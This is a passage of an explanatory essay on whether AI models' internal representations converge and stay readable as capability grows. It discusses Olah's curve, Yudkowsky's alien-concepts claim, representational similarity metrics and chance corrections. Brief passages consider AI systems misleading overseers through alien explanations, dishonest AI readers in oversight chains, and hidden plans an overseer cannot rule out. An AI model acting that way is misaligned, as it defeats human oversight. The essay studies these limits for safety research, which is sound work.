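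Commenting on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah wrote that he had drawn the curve for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He did see some pattern like this in image models. Among networks that recognise handwritten digits, one with no hidden layer is easy to understand and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Large convolutional networks, a design suited to images, are perhaps slightly easier, and AlexNet and InceptionV1 are easier still. He called these observations unsystematic and listed other possible causes. The less readable models may have overfitted, learning peculiarities of their training examples. They may also store more features than they have neurons, so that each neuron helps represent several. Researchers call this superposition, and Olah suspected it was the main obstacle to understanding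 language models.

The cause matters because any reader would find confused concepts hard to interpret, whereas a tool such as an SAE can in principle separate features that share neurons. The dip may also occur only in image models. In the same discussion, Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that it exists in language models, because one-layer transformers had proved easier to interpret than large ones.

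### The claim that AI thinks in alien concepts

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, listed reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Reason 33 in the version published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He thought that even someone who could see what its numbers represented would probably find little that translated into comprehensible human thinking. This version of the claim has no capability threshold, since GPT-3 was well below human level at most tasks.

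In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth (2024) reads Yudkowsky as rejecting the natural abstraction hypothesis and expecting AI systems' concepts to keep getting more alien as the systems become more powerful. Wentworth gives a probability of about 10 to 20 per cent that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* also predicts that a model's concepts will diverge further from human ones as it grows more capable, especially above human level.

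Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth was milder than his original claim. He said it would not surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, because such thoughts help predict the natural world. He expected more divergence in concepts about actions and what they make possible, and the most in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works. For example, whether a problem is "easy to understand" depends on who is trying to understand it, and an AI might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective, so the concepts people most want to find in an AI may be the hardest to locate.

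A system that predicts people's behaviour needs some model of their concepts. "Some thoughts on human abstractions" accepts this but argues that it may not help much. For example, an AI might have to predict what a camera will record in a place where people sort objects into trees and non-trees. It would benefit from modelling how people decide, including their mistakes about convincing fakes, but it may use quite different categories to predict the objects themselves. Someone who finds the concept "tree" in its representations may have found only its model of human judgement. Human-like features in a network are therefore weak evidence that the network relies on human concepts when it reasons about the world.

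### Whether greater capability needs new concepts

The case for a barrier between a weaker reader and a stronger system rests on three premises:

1. Past some level, greater capability requires concepts that the weaker system lacks.
2. The weaker system cannot build these from its existing concepts at a bearable cost.
3. Neither teaching nor translation can close the gap.

If all three are true, the weaker system can't read the part of the stronger system's representations that makes it stronger, though it may be able to read much of the rest.

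*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) gives several reasons to think that more capable systems will need new concepts. There may be many ways to divide up reality, and the human way partly reflects human needs and brains. Better categories may exist for a given task, such as answering difficult scientific questions. The world's basic structure may also be so unlike the everyday picture that any system modelling it more accurately will abandon that picture.

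According to the essay, this will probably not affect every kind of concept. Physicists have replaced the ancient Greeks' ideas about fundamental matter, while the concept of a dog has hardly changed. The essay argues that Olah's final fall is unlikely for perceptual concepts, because there may be no better way to identify things than by the features people already use. It describes alien concepts as very likely in mathematics and theoretical science. It also predicts them in specialised activities, where an AI could invent categories for its own purposes, as people invented the pawn when they created chess.

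A system can become more capable without new concepts, by remembering more, searching further ahead or making fewer mistakes. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes superhuman ability from content that people cannot express. It notes that a scientific idea can become part of human science once someone formulates it, even if no existing research community was likely to produce it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that superhuman machines will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts because, by definition, they can do things that people don't yet know how to do. But that shows only that people lack a skill, which may consist of applying familiar concepts faster or more accurately.

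Another objection is that alien concepts should not appear until a system is well past human level. If people have missed a useful concept, they presumably lacked data, computing power or some other resource, and an AI with similar resources should miss it too. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah, an AI safety researcher, predicts that more powerful systems will be easier to interpret because they will use features that people also use. Summarising the conversation in the Alignment Newsletter in 2020, he guessed that systems ten times as intelligent as people would probably still use concepts people can understand, but he expected sufficiently intelligent systems to find better, alien ones eventually.

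This reply assumes that different systems discover concepts in roughly the same order. If many sets of concepts are about equally useful, an AI could reach human level with a set that people never developed. People would have trouble noticing useful patterns that their brains are badly suited to represent. Even if the order is the same, a shortage of data or computing power that held people back won't restrict a system with vastly more of both. The objection is therefore a better reason to expect a late barrier than none. The premise itself is most plausible for theoretical work far beyond human ability and least plausible for recognising ordinary objects.

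### The cost of building a concept

*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) argues that understanding has a physical limit. In its account, a person understands a strategy by breaking it into steps, none more complex than a human brain can handle. If the strategy can't be broken down this way, a person can check that it succeeded but can't understand why. The paper concludes that as a system's predictions approach the best possible, its interpretability must fall for an observer whose capacity stays fixed.

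Its main example is move 37 by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took the move for a mistake and later recognised it as decisive. The argument depends on AlphaGo's strategy being impossible to break down, and the example doesn't establish that. The strategy may have an explanation that is merely long, or that nobody has found.

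Olah responds to the concern about effort by arguing that a long description can still be comprehensible. Programmers write code that people can follow, and a compiler turns it into instructions for a machine. Olah, as Hubinger reports, imagines doing something like the reverse with a neural network, turning it into readable code. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the network and a person could still understand it. Hewitt and colleagues likewise accept that any concept may have a description in ordinary language, though perhaps a long and cumbersome one. They propose coining new words for such concepts, since it would be hard to discuss buildings if people had to define "house" each time.

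A well-chosen intermediate concept can make a complicated concept much easier to define. Suppose a concept applies when an odd number of 20 yes-or-no properties are true. A reader who defines it by listing every qualifying combination needs 2¹⁹, or 524,288, combinations, none of which can be merged. A reader who can track whether the count so far is odd or even needs only 19 updates after the first property. Each additional property doubles the list but adds only one update. The difficulty of understanding a stronger system may therefore depend less on how complicated its concepts are than on whether the reader can form the intermediate concepts.

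The Linux kernel is a favourable comparison because programmers wrote it in named parts that other programmers could understand. A network may not divide so neatly. Hewitt and colleagues point out that even a complete map of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* hasn't given researchers a meaningful understanding of the worm. Olah's hope depends on his impression that networks learn meaningful features and that researchers could understand them all with enough effort.

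A translation can also be simple to specify but take a lot of work to carry out. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* describes a person with a computer that simulates every molecule in a room. If asked what is happening in the room, the person understands the question and has all the information, but must still work hard to extract an answer. Wentworth considers the opposite direction, where an AI has to express human concepts in its own terms. In an extreme case, a faithful translation would be too long to fit inside the AI. He thinks the more realistic worry is that it would fit but be long, so developers would need great precision to instil it.

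Olah's objection refutes the claim that humans cannot, even in principle, understand long explanations. A team with years to study one model could work through an explanation the size of an operating system, but someone who must approve an AI's actions within minutes could not, so the objection is less reassuring for practical oversight.

### Teaching, translation and delegation

In the text published by MIRI, Yudkowsky's best-known example of a gap that explanation can't close is an air conditioner shown to people in the thirteenth century. They could examine the complete design and still not understand why cold air comes out, because it relies on physical laws they don't know.

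Medieval people could, however, have learned those laws, since they had much the same brains as students who now learn how refrigeration works. The example therefore shows a lack of knowledge that teaching could in principle fix. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests how an AI might teach people. The AI would give a person examples of one of its concepts and quiz them to find gaps in their understanding. The person would then predict whether the concept applies to new cases, and the researchers would compare these predictions with the AI's own classifications. Chess grandmasters have already learned concepts from the game-playing program AlphaZero, and Hewitt and colleagues describe these concepts as "alien, but learnable".

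Hewitt and colleagues add that a new concept must be close enough to what the learner already understands. They take this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied what learners can do with help but not alone. Top grandmasters are good students for AlphaZero because they are nearer to its level than other players. The grandmasters' success shows that a superhuman concept can be teachable, but it provides little evidence about much larger gaps in capability.

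Yudkowsky's position is less absolute than the air conditioner example might suggest. He writes that none of the difficulties on his list would be impossible for human science with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He worries that people won't have that much time or be able to recover from their mistakes. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises a further problem, that a system could more easily lie or mislead if it explained itself in alien terms. Testing the learner on new cases offers some protection, but a learner can pass with a concept that matches the AI's on those cases and differs elsewhere.

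Translation has a firmer guarantee, but only for some concepts. The theorem by Wentworth and Lorell guarantees that if a weak reader's concept meets certain conditions, as temperature does, it can be recovered from a much stronger system's variables wherever the two systems' predictions match. Wentworth and Lorell apply the same reasoning to science, where a concept from an old theory can carry over to a new one if the old theory's predictions were correct. The guarantee does not cover the concepts behind predictions that only the stronger system can make, which are the concepts the barrier argument is about.

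Delegation is another possible way around the problem. Shah suggests that AI systems ten times as intelligent as people should take over the oversight of significantly stronger ones. A longer chain of readers, each slightly stronger than the last, might bridge a gap too wide for a single reader, but small losses would accumulate. If each of ten readers passed on 95 per cent of what it received, and the losses were independent, only about 60 per cent would reach the end. The person at the end would also have to accept an answer in familiar terms, such as whether a plan is likely to injure anyone, without learning the concepts behind it. That answer may be enough, but only if the readers in the chain are honest as well as capable.

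Yudkowsky argues that people cannot work out all the consequences of a plan devised by a system that knows more about the world than they do. This worry would remain even if people could read the system's internal representations perfectly, because they could understand every concept in the plan and still not foresee what it would lead to.

### Where the barrier might lie

A barrier could plausibly appear at middling capability, near human level, or wherever the system being read (the target) gets too far ahead of its reader. These possibilities have different consequences for AI systems reading each other.

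The dip in Olah's curve at middling capability comes from the target's own limitations. Its concepts are confused, so a more intelligent reader can describe the confusion better but gains little else. Two middling systems may also have trouble reading each other, because there are many ways to approximate a concept badly. Making the target more capable solves the problem. This part of the curve is compatible with the convergence view and close to Huh and colleagues' capacity hypothesis.

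A barrier fixed near human level would be more serious. In the strict form of this view, concepts beyond that level become harder for every reader to understand, however capable. This could happen if training on human writing and tasks keeps systems close to a common set of concepts until they surpass human level, after which they develop in different directions. The strict form requires many good sets of alien concepts, with no strong reason for systems to prefer one. On the convergence view, superhuman systems would settle on the same set.

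If the barrier depends on the gap in capability between two systems, a small language model could already be unable to follow a larger one, while two superhuman systems of equal ability could still understand each other. This version fits Hubinger's suggestion about human overseers and the conclusion of *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, which applies to an observer of fixed capacity. It is also compatible with convergence, because the strongest systems could become more alike while becoming harder for people to read.

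| Place of the barrier | Target improves, reader stays the same | Reader improves, target stays the same | Equal systems improve together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling capability | Reading gets harder, then easier | Little gain if the target's concepts are confused | Reading is hardest in the middle |
| Fixed point near human level | Reading gets harder past that point for every reader | Little gain if the target is past the point | Reading fails past the point |
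| Gap between reader and target | Reading gets harder once the target is far enough ahead | Reading gets easier | Reading remains possible at every level |

A barrier could appear at more than one of these places. Olah's curve, for example, has both a dip and a later fall. Human level isn't a single point, since a system may be far better than people at one task and worse at another. A test of the fixed-point version therefore has to compare people and AI within one field and, if the distinction between perceptual and theoretical concepts is right, on one kind of concept at a time.

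The result also depends on whether researchers measure the number of concepts a reader understands or the share. Suppose a reader understands 90 of a small model's 100 concepts and 300 of a larger model's 1,000. The number has more than tripled, while the share has fallen from 90 to 30 per cent. A developer looking for one familiar concept might do better with the larger model, but an overseer who needs to rule out hidden plans would have 700 unexplained concepts instead of 10.

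Experiments with people alone can't show whether the barrier sits at a fixed level of capability near human level or depends on the gap between reader and target, because both views predict that people will struggle to read AI systems well ahead of them. The clearest test would pair two AI systems of equal ability, both well above human level in the same field. If they read each other easily while people can't read either one, the gap is the obstacle. Experiments on small open models can test whether a weak reader becomes less able to read a target as the target gets stronger, but they can't show whether superhuman systems could still read each other.

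## The view that systems share broad categories and differ in detail and reasoning

On both the convergence and barrier views, capability determines how well systems can read each other. On a third view, capability matters less. Systems share coarse categories, such as animals and vehicles, because the world and their training data impose them. Whether weak or strong, systems differ in how they organise finer distinctions and in what they compute from those distinctions.

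A system that confuses animals with vehicles will fail at almost any task involving either, so nearly every kind of training corrects the mistake. Few tasks depend on whether a spaniel is more like a terrier or a poodle, so systems can represent these similarities differently without losing accuracy. How each system represents them will depend on its design, data and training objective. Systems can also reason differently whenever several methods give the right answer. Greater capability removes errors, but it does little to make systems converge on one working method, unless larger systems all tend toward the simplest, as Huh and colleagues suggest.

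### The Umwelt of a neural network

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the German word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee can't see red, but it sees ultraviolet signals from flowers that people can't. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to neural networks. An animal's Umwelt depends on its surroundings, senses, possible actions, goals and energy supply, and a network's depends on its architecture, training data and objective. The hypothesis is that two systems develop similar representations where these constraints overlap. A network trained to recognise dog breeds detects different features from one trained to find tumours, and neither is a better model of the world.

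Bansal and colleagues described the Anna Karenina scenario, in which differences between systems are flaws that should shrink as the systems improve. Bosch and colleagues reply that many differences are systematic and useful. The Bogong moth has visual neurons that work as a star compass, and mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, while people have three. Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal, since vision, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid object in the way. But they attribute the similarity of today's models to a shared "human-centric Umwelt", because people took the photographs, named the categories and chose the tasks. This explanation fits the experiments by Li, Vu and colleagues, in which similarity was higher when data or tasks overlapped more.

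Bosch and colleagues predict that more brain capacity and more data would not give a bee human representations. That is plausible if the bee's eyes and way of life stay the same. But developers often add new kinds of data and tasks as they make general-purpose AI systems more capable. The constraints on these systems may then overlap more over time, in which case the Umwelt hypothesis would itself predict convergence among them. The hypothesis can also explain almost any result afterwards, since any two systems share some constraints and not others. To test it, researchers would have to specify in advance which constraints matter, then compare models with much more varied designs, data and objectives, as Bosch and colleagues recommend.

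### Coarse and fine agreement between language models

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, tested whether models' agreement depends on how fine the comparison is. They measured the distances between representations of 10,000 web sentences in each of 16 language models with up to about 7 billion parameters, then correlated the models' rankings of these distances. The average correlation was about 0.53 for all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 for pairs in which one sentence was among the other's 50 nearest neighbours in either model. Part of this drop may come from noise, since close neighbours are all at similar distances and a little noise can reorder them.

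Wu and Khosla also changed the sentences that one model received while leaving the other's alone. Changes such as replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" with "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel" cut the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. Changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" made almost no difference. The models' agreement on such sentences seems to depend largely on the words in them. Each model may still represent who advised whom, but in a way that barely affects the distances. When both models received lists of made-up words, the correlation was still 0.31, so a good part of the agreement has nothing to do with meaning.

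*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split. Concepts related by topic formed clear clusters in three of four models, but synonyms did so in only one.

*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) seems to find the opposite. It compared transformers with state-space models, which compress the preceding text into a memory of fixed size. The overall layouts of their vectors differed greatly, with the transformers' vectors varying mostly along a single direction and the state-space models' vectors along many. Yet at corresponding depths, each token's nearest neighbours closely matched across the two kinds of model.

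Wu and Khosla averaged over whole sentences and included many kinds of model, whereas Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared single tokens in models that split text into tokens identically. A token's nearest neighbours may often be the same word in similar contexts, which would be easy for models to match on. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also found that the transformers' dominant direction held no disproportionate share of the factual information they tested for. The overall shape of a representation can therefore differ between models that share broad categories, and the third view is about the categories.

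In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why systems might share abstract representations. They generated artificial languages from grammars with the same upper levels, representing meaning, and different lower levels, representing vocabulary and local word order. Transformers trained on these languages represented a sentence and its translation most similarly in the middle layers, even when a separate model learned each language. The more levels the grammars shared, the more similar the representations were. But the theory covers differences in wording, not fine distinctions of meaning. In the theory, similarity also increases as models learn more of the grammar, which fits the convergence view better than the claim that capability makes little difference.

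### What a shared pattern is about

Even a perfect match between two models' patterns of similarity would not show what their representations are about. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised this difficulty, known as the disjunction problem, for theories of the mind. Suppose a person has the same mental state when seeing a dog and when seeing a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog, or horse in poor light" and can never be mistaken. Correlation alone cannot establish that the state represents dogs and is wrong about the horse.

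*The Concept of Representation in ML* applies the argument to convergence. Similarity scores measure how internal states vary with inputs, so they can't be used to tell apart contents that vary in the same way. For example, one image model might group photographs by whether they show a dog, and another by whether they show a lawn. If the test photographs that show dogs are exactly the ones that show lawns, the two models match perfectly. A reader who relied on the match would mislabel the second model's representation.

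Many philosophers answer Fodor by tying content to function. A state represents dogs if evolution or learning has given it the function of guiding the system's responses to dogs. Its content then depends as much on how later parts of the system use it as on what triggers it. In Nicholas Shea's version of the theory, learning can supply the function, so the theory can apply to networks that never evolved.

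Defenders of convergence can adopt the more modest reading of their hypothesis, which doesn't require the shared structure to match reality. Two models that both misclassify a horse as a dog can still read each other's representations, although neither would correct the other's error.

A bolder reply is that enough relations can fix content. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, hold that a vector has meaning only through its relations to other vectors. They cite work by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched images to words without paired examples, using only the similarities within each model. On a small problem with ten categories, the matching was up to 100 per cent correct. An image classifier built this way reached 51.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A rich pattern of relations thus rules out most wrong interpretations, but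 it can't rule out those that coincide on every input, like the dogs and lawns. Ramidi and Scharp reject the Platonic conclusion because the shared structure may reflect the human conditions that produced all the data. *Reality and Practice* likewise interprets convergence as agreement with the way people use categories.

Researchers can also test directly how a model uses its representations. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma4-12B-it, an open model, sums and subtractions as text or as images. For each format, they found 22 directions along which swapping the model's internal values swapped its answer. Using one format's directions on the other recovered 53.2 per cent of the effect, which rose to 91.4 per cent after a rotation and a change of scale. The model therefore uses the same arrangement of numbers in both formats, in different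 coordinates. CKA could not have shown this, because it ignores rotation and doesn't test whether the model uses a representation. The experiment covers one model at a time and answers below 100, so it provides little evidence about whether separate models would pass the same test.

### Similar representations on problems that models fail

*Convergence Without Understanding*, published in May 2026, is the main study behind the claim that models can represent a problem similarly but reason about it differently. Muhammad Usama and Dong Eui Chang, of the Korean university KAIST, compared 16 language models from 8 families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems, 200 each from standard tests of mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. At every layer, they recorded the vector for the problem's last token, before the model began its answer.

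Most of the scores are averages over the 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models, which solved between 24.5 and 70.9 per cent of the problems. Usama and Chang counted a problem as hard if at most 4 of the 14 models solved it and as easy if at least 10 did.

| Comparison | CKA | Shared nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Easy problems | 0.830 | 0.584 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 | |
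| Layers after the "decision" | 0.274 | |
| Trained models, all problems | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| Untrained models, all problems | 0.864 | 0.592 |

The models' representations were more alike on problems the models failed than on those they solved. This gap was about as large when Usama and Chang added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Agreement on answers doesn't explain the gap, since pairs of models had a higher CKA on problems they answered differently (0.951) than on those they answered the same way (0.906). Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over the text on hard problems, which limits how much their representations can differ. Measurements on six models fit this explanation but show only a correlation.

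Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, while questions of science or common sense allow many methods. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and they predict the same pattern in formal logic.

To separate taking in a problem from answering it, Usama and Chang trained a probe at each layer to predict whether the model would get the answer right. They split each model at the layer where the probe first did better than chance. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before this layer and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models. They conclude that models perceive problems in a shared way but reason about them differently.

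They also tested whether models use the information that they share. A probe trained on one model was 66 per cent accurate at predicting whether another would answer correctly, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions behind this prediction changed only 1.5 per cent of answers, or 5.5 per cent on a larger set of problems. This is weak evidence that shared representations go unused, because a sign that a problem looks difficult could help to predict failure without being used to work out the answer.

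### Whether the scores show different reasoning

"Before" and "after" are misleading names for the two groups of layers. Both scores come from the last token of the problem, before the model has written anything, so "after" means deeper in the network. The probe predicts whether the answer will be correct, not what the answer will be. A model's early layers might encode that a problem looks easy well before the model solves it, or the model might choose an answer before anything in its vectors indicates whether that answer is correct.

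A larger difficulty is that untrained networks, which have random weights, reach 0.864, so a score of 0.875 in the early layers is little evidence that trained models have learned a common way of perceiving problems. The score for hard problems is also close to the untrained level. The untrained score covers all 800 problems together, so we can't tell from it whether random networks would also be more alike on the hard ones. If they were, the cause would be the wording or format of those problems and not a failure of reasoning.

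Usama and Chang infer from the same comparison that training makes models less similar. The similarity scores fall with training, but untrained networks may agree mainly on superficial properties, such as a problem's length or the words it contains. Trained models could agree less overall and still share more information worth reading.

A CKA of 0.274 also doesn't establish that the models reason differently. As model D showed earlier, a low CKA doesn't rule out translation without loss. CKA can also miss real differences. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues altered the internal organisation of digit-recognition networks, and CKA did not detect the change. Raw CKA also needs correcting for model size, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

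The last layers of a language model prepare its next token, and models from different families have different vocabularies. The vectors in those layers could therefore diverge because the models express an answer differently, even if they reached it in the same way. In the theory of Doshi and colleagues, similarity falls near the output for a similar reason. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Their study is a good reason to distrust a single similarity score for a whole model, but it doesn't show whether the models reason differently. Stitching the models together at their later layers would test that more directly.

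### Intelligibility by kind of content

Later work supports the narrower claim that what models share depends on the subject. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace*, examined 50 language models on three collections of exam questions. For each model and collection, they found the directions that best separate right answers from wrong ones. Within one collection, these directions matched closely even between unrelated models, with scores of up to 0.87 compared with about 0.001 for random directions, but directions from different collections had almost nothing in common. Models seem to share something about correctness, but a system that had learned to recognise it in one subject might not recognise it in another.

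*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from Usama and Chang's results and argues that models with similar representations need not have similar abilities. A model may represent Newton and the apple as closely related yet be unable to retrieve a particular detail about them from millions of words earlier. In a small experiment, a model with a memory of 64 numbers failed almost every exact retrieval. Adding one attention layer, which can access the whole text, eliminated the errors. The layer also gave the model more memory, so the experiment did not compare models with equal memory. Still, someone who could read what such a model associates with Newton would not know from that what it can recall.

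If the third view is right, systems do not become unreadable at any single level of capability. One model might recover the topic of a text and the numbers in it from another's vectors, but miss the difference between near-synonyms and predict wrongly how the other will reach its answer. Capability would still have an indirect effect, because a stronger system draws more fine distinctions. If systems differ mainly in these, the unreadable share of its representations could grow gradually while the broad categories stay readable. The evidence comes from language models far weaker than the strongest systems of 2026, so there could still be a threshold for some particular kind of content at higher levels of capability.

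The view also predicts that two equally strong systems with very different training may read each other less well than a small and a large model from the same family. If the capability gap were the main obstacle, the equally strong pair should do better. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the capability gap fixed while varying how much the systems' training overlaps, and scoring each kind of content separately.

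## Does similarity rise with capability once measurement errors are removed?

More capable models are usually larger, with longer vectors and more layers, both of which can raise a similarity score even when two models have nothing in common. Huh and colleagues reported that better language models agreed more with image models, but this trend might therefore come partly from the measurement. Several groups have since repeated the comparison with corrections for size, stricter definitions of agreement and far more data. Their results support the narrower claim that better language models agree more with image models about broad groups of inputs.

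### How size raises the scores of unrelated models

Suppose two models represent the same n inputs with vectors of d numbers, and every number is random and independent of the others. The models share nothing, so their similarity score should be near zero. Raw CKA can be far above zero because it compares the models' tables of similarities between inputs, and these tables include each input's similarity to itself. If the numbers average zero and have a variance of 1, an input's inner product with itself is about d. Its inner product with a different input averages zero and is typically about √d in size.

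CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the sizes of the tables. The n diagonal entries contribute about nd² to the sum, and the products of the other entries roughly cancel. The squares of each table's entries add up to about nd² on the diagonal and n²d elsewhere. For two models of equal width, this gives

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = r / (1 + r), where r = d/n

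With vectors of 4,096 numbers and 1,024 inputs, r is 4 and two unrelated models have a CKA score of about 0.8. When the vectors have many more numbers than there are inputs, almost all pairs of inputs are equally dissimilar in both models, and this match raises the score.

mKNN doesn't have this problem. Two random lists of k neighbours, drawn from the n − 1 other inputs, share a fraction k/(n − 1) on average, however wide the vectors are. The table gives the chance scores for 1,024 inputs.

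| Width of both models | Chance CKA | Chance mKNN (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Trained models have lower chance scores than random vectors of the same width, because their vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. According to Shi and colleagues, the average CKA after random re-pairing of the inputs is exactly √(P₁P₂)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and P₁ and P₂ are the models' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variance. Two models with an effective dimension of 50 would score only about 0.05 by chance on 1,024 inputs, even if their vectors had 4,096 numbers.

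Width still affects CKA scores in practice. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić compared image models of different widths from the same families on the same 1,024 images. The chance level of CKA rose with the models' combined width (correlation 0.88). They also proved that, in a simple case where two models share part of their signal, raw CKA approaches 1 as the vectors get wider, whatever the true similarity.

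Depth adds a second error because Huh and colleagues reported the best score among all pairs of layers, and the best of many scores tends to be high even if all of them are due to chance. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected excess of the best score grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, so their bound is about a quarter higher for the deeper models. This effect is modest, but it adds to the effect of width, since deeper models are usually wider too.

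### What remains after a correction for chance

Gröger and colleagues correct both errors by shuffling. They keep each model's vectors as they are but pair them wrongly, so that the vector for one image goes with the caption of another. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. After several hundred shuffles, they take the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed, and convert the real score s to

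corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or to zero if s is below τ. A raw CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, while a raw mKNN of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14. To correct for depth, they apply the same shuffle to every layer, record the best score among all pairs of layers, and take the threshold from these best scores.

The method worked on artificial data. When two unrelated random networks processed the same inputs, raw CKA rose with the width of the vectors, but corrected CKA stayed at zero.

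Gröger and colleagues then used the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as Huh and colleagues. They compared each of 12 language models with each of 17 image models, 204 pairs in all, and correlated each similarity score with the language models' ranking by performance. The unbiased version of CKA in the table leaves out each input's similarity to itself.

| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, corrected |
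|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of score, but the tendency for CKA to rise with capability weakened. Huh and colleagues had based their case on mKNN, so their main result still held. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Since the 204 pairs contain only 12 language models from three families, the correlations rest on much less independent evidence than the number of pairs suggests.

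Bangachev and colleagues propose a reason why objects might have the same neighbours in different models while the layout differs. In their account, two objects that share many attributes end up close together in every good model, but each model weights the attributes differently, so the distances between objects vary.

They also suggest that greater width might produce real similarity. Wider vectors leave more room for the directions of different attributes to be nearly perpendicular, so the attributes interfere less with one another. They used sparse autoencoders to find these directions in 30 sets of representations, and the directions were closer to perpendicular in the wider ones. This is compatible with the correction, because similarity of this kind depends on matching the right inputs. Shuffling would destroy it, so it would count as similarity above chance.

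A more serious objection, from Shi and colleagues, is that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove or reverse a trend. The threshold tends to reflect the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the best real score. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45. The corrected scores are 0.38 and 0.27, so the smaller model now ranks higher. If the larger model's 0.60 came from a pair of layers with a chance score of only 0.10, the correction has lowered its score because of a different pair.

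The test covered four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with image models, using the best pair of layers each time.

| Family | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead compared layers chosen in advance, from the middle or end of each language model, the corrected trend kept its original sign in all four families. They therefore consider it an open question whether the overall layout converges.

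Their explanation does not fully explain the results. For LLaMA-1, they also corrected each pair of layers separately before taking the best score. They expected the trend to survive, but it still reversed, to −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The results for unbiased CKA also conflict. Its trend disappeared in the 204 pairs but changed by 0.06 or less within each of the four families. Gröger and colleagues correlated across all families together, so differences between families may explain the conflict.

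Another result from Shi and colleagues casts some doubt on mKNN too. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme values before comparing vectors. With clipping, the middle layers of larger BLOOMZ models agreed more with image models, and the trend was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN. When Shi and colleagues only scaled the vectors to equal length, the trends reversed to −1.00 and −0.92. This result covers one model family at one depth, but it shows that a seemingly minor preprocessing choice can determine whether similarity rises or falls with size.

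### Neighbours, links and distances

mKNN and CKA differ in two ways at once. mKNN covers only small neighbourhoods and ignores distances, while CKA covers all the inputs and depends on distances. Junwon You, Mihyun Jang and colleagues separated these two differences in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026).

They needed a score that covers all the inputs but ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree. This is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, directly or through other inputs. With n inputs, the tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of these links that two models have in common. On the same 204 pairs, after correction by shuffling, the score generally rose with model size, as mKNN did. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.968.

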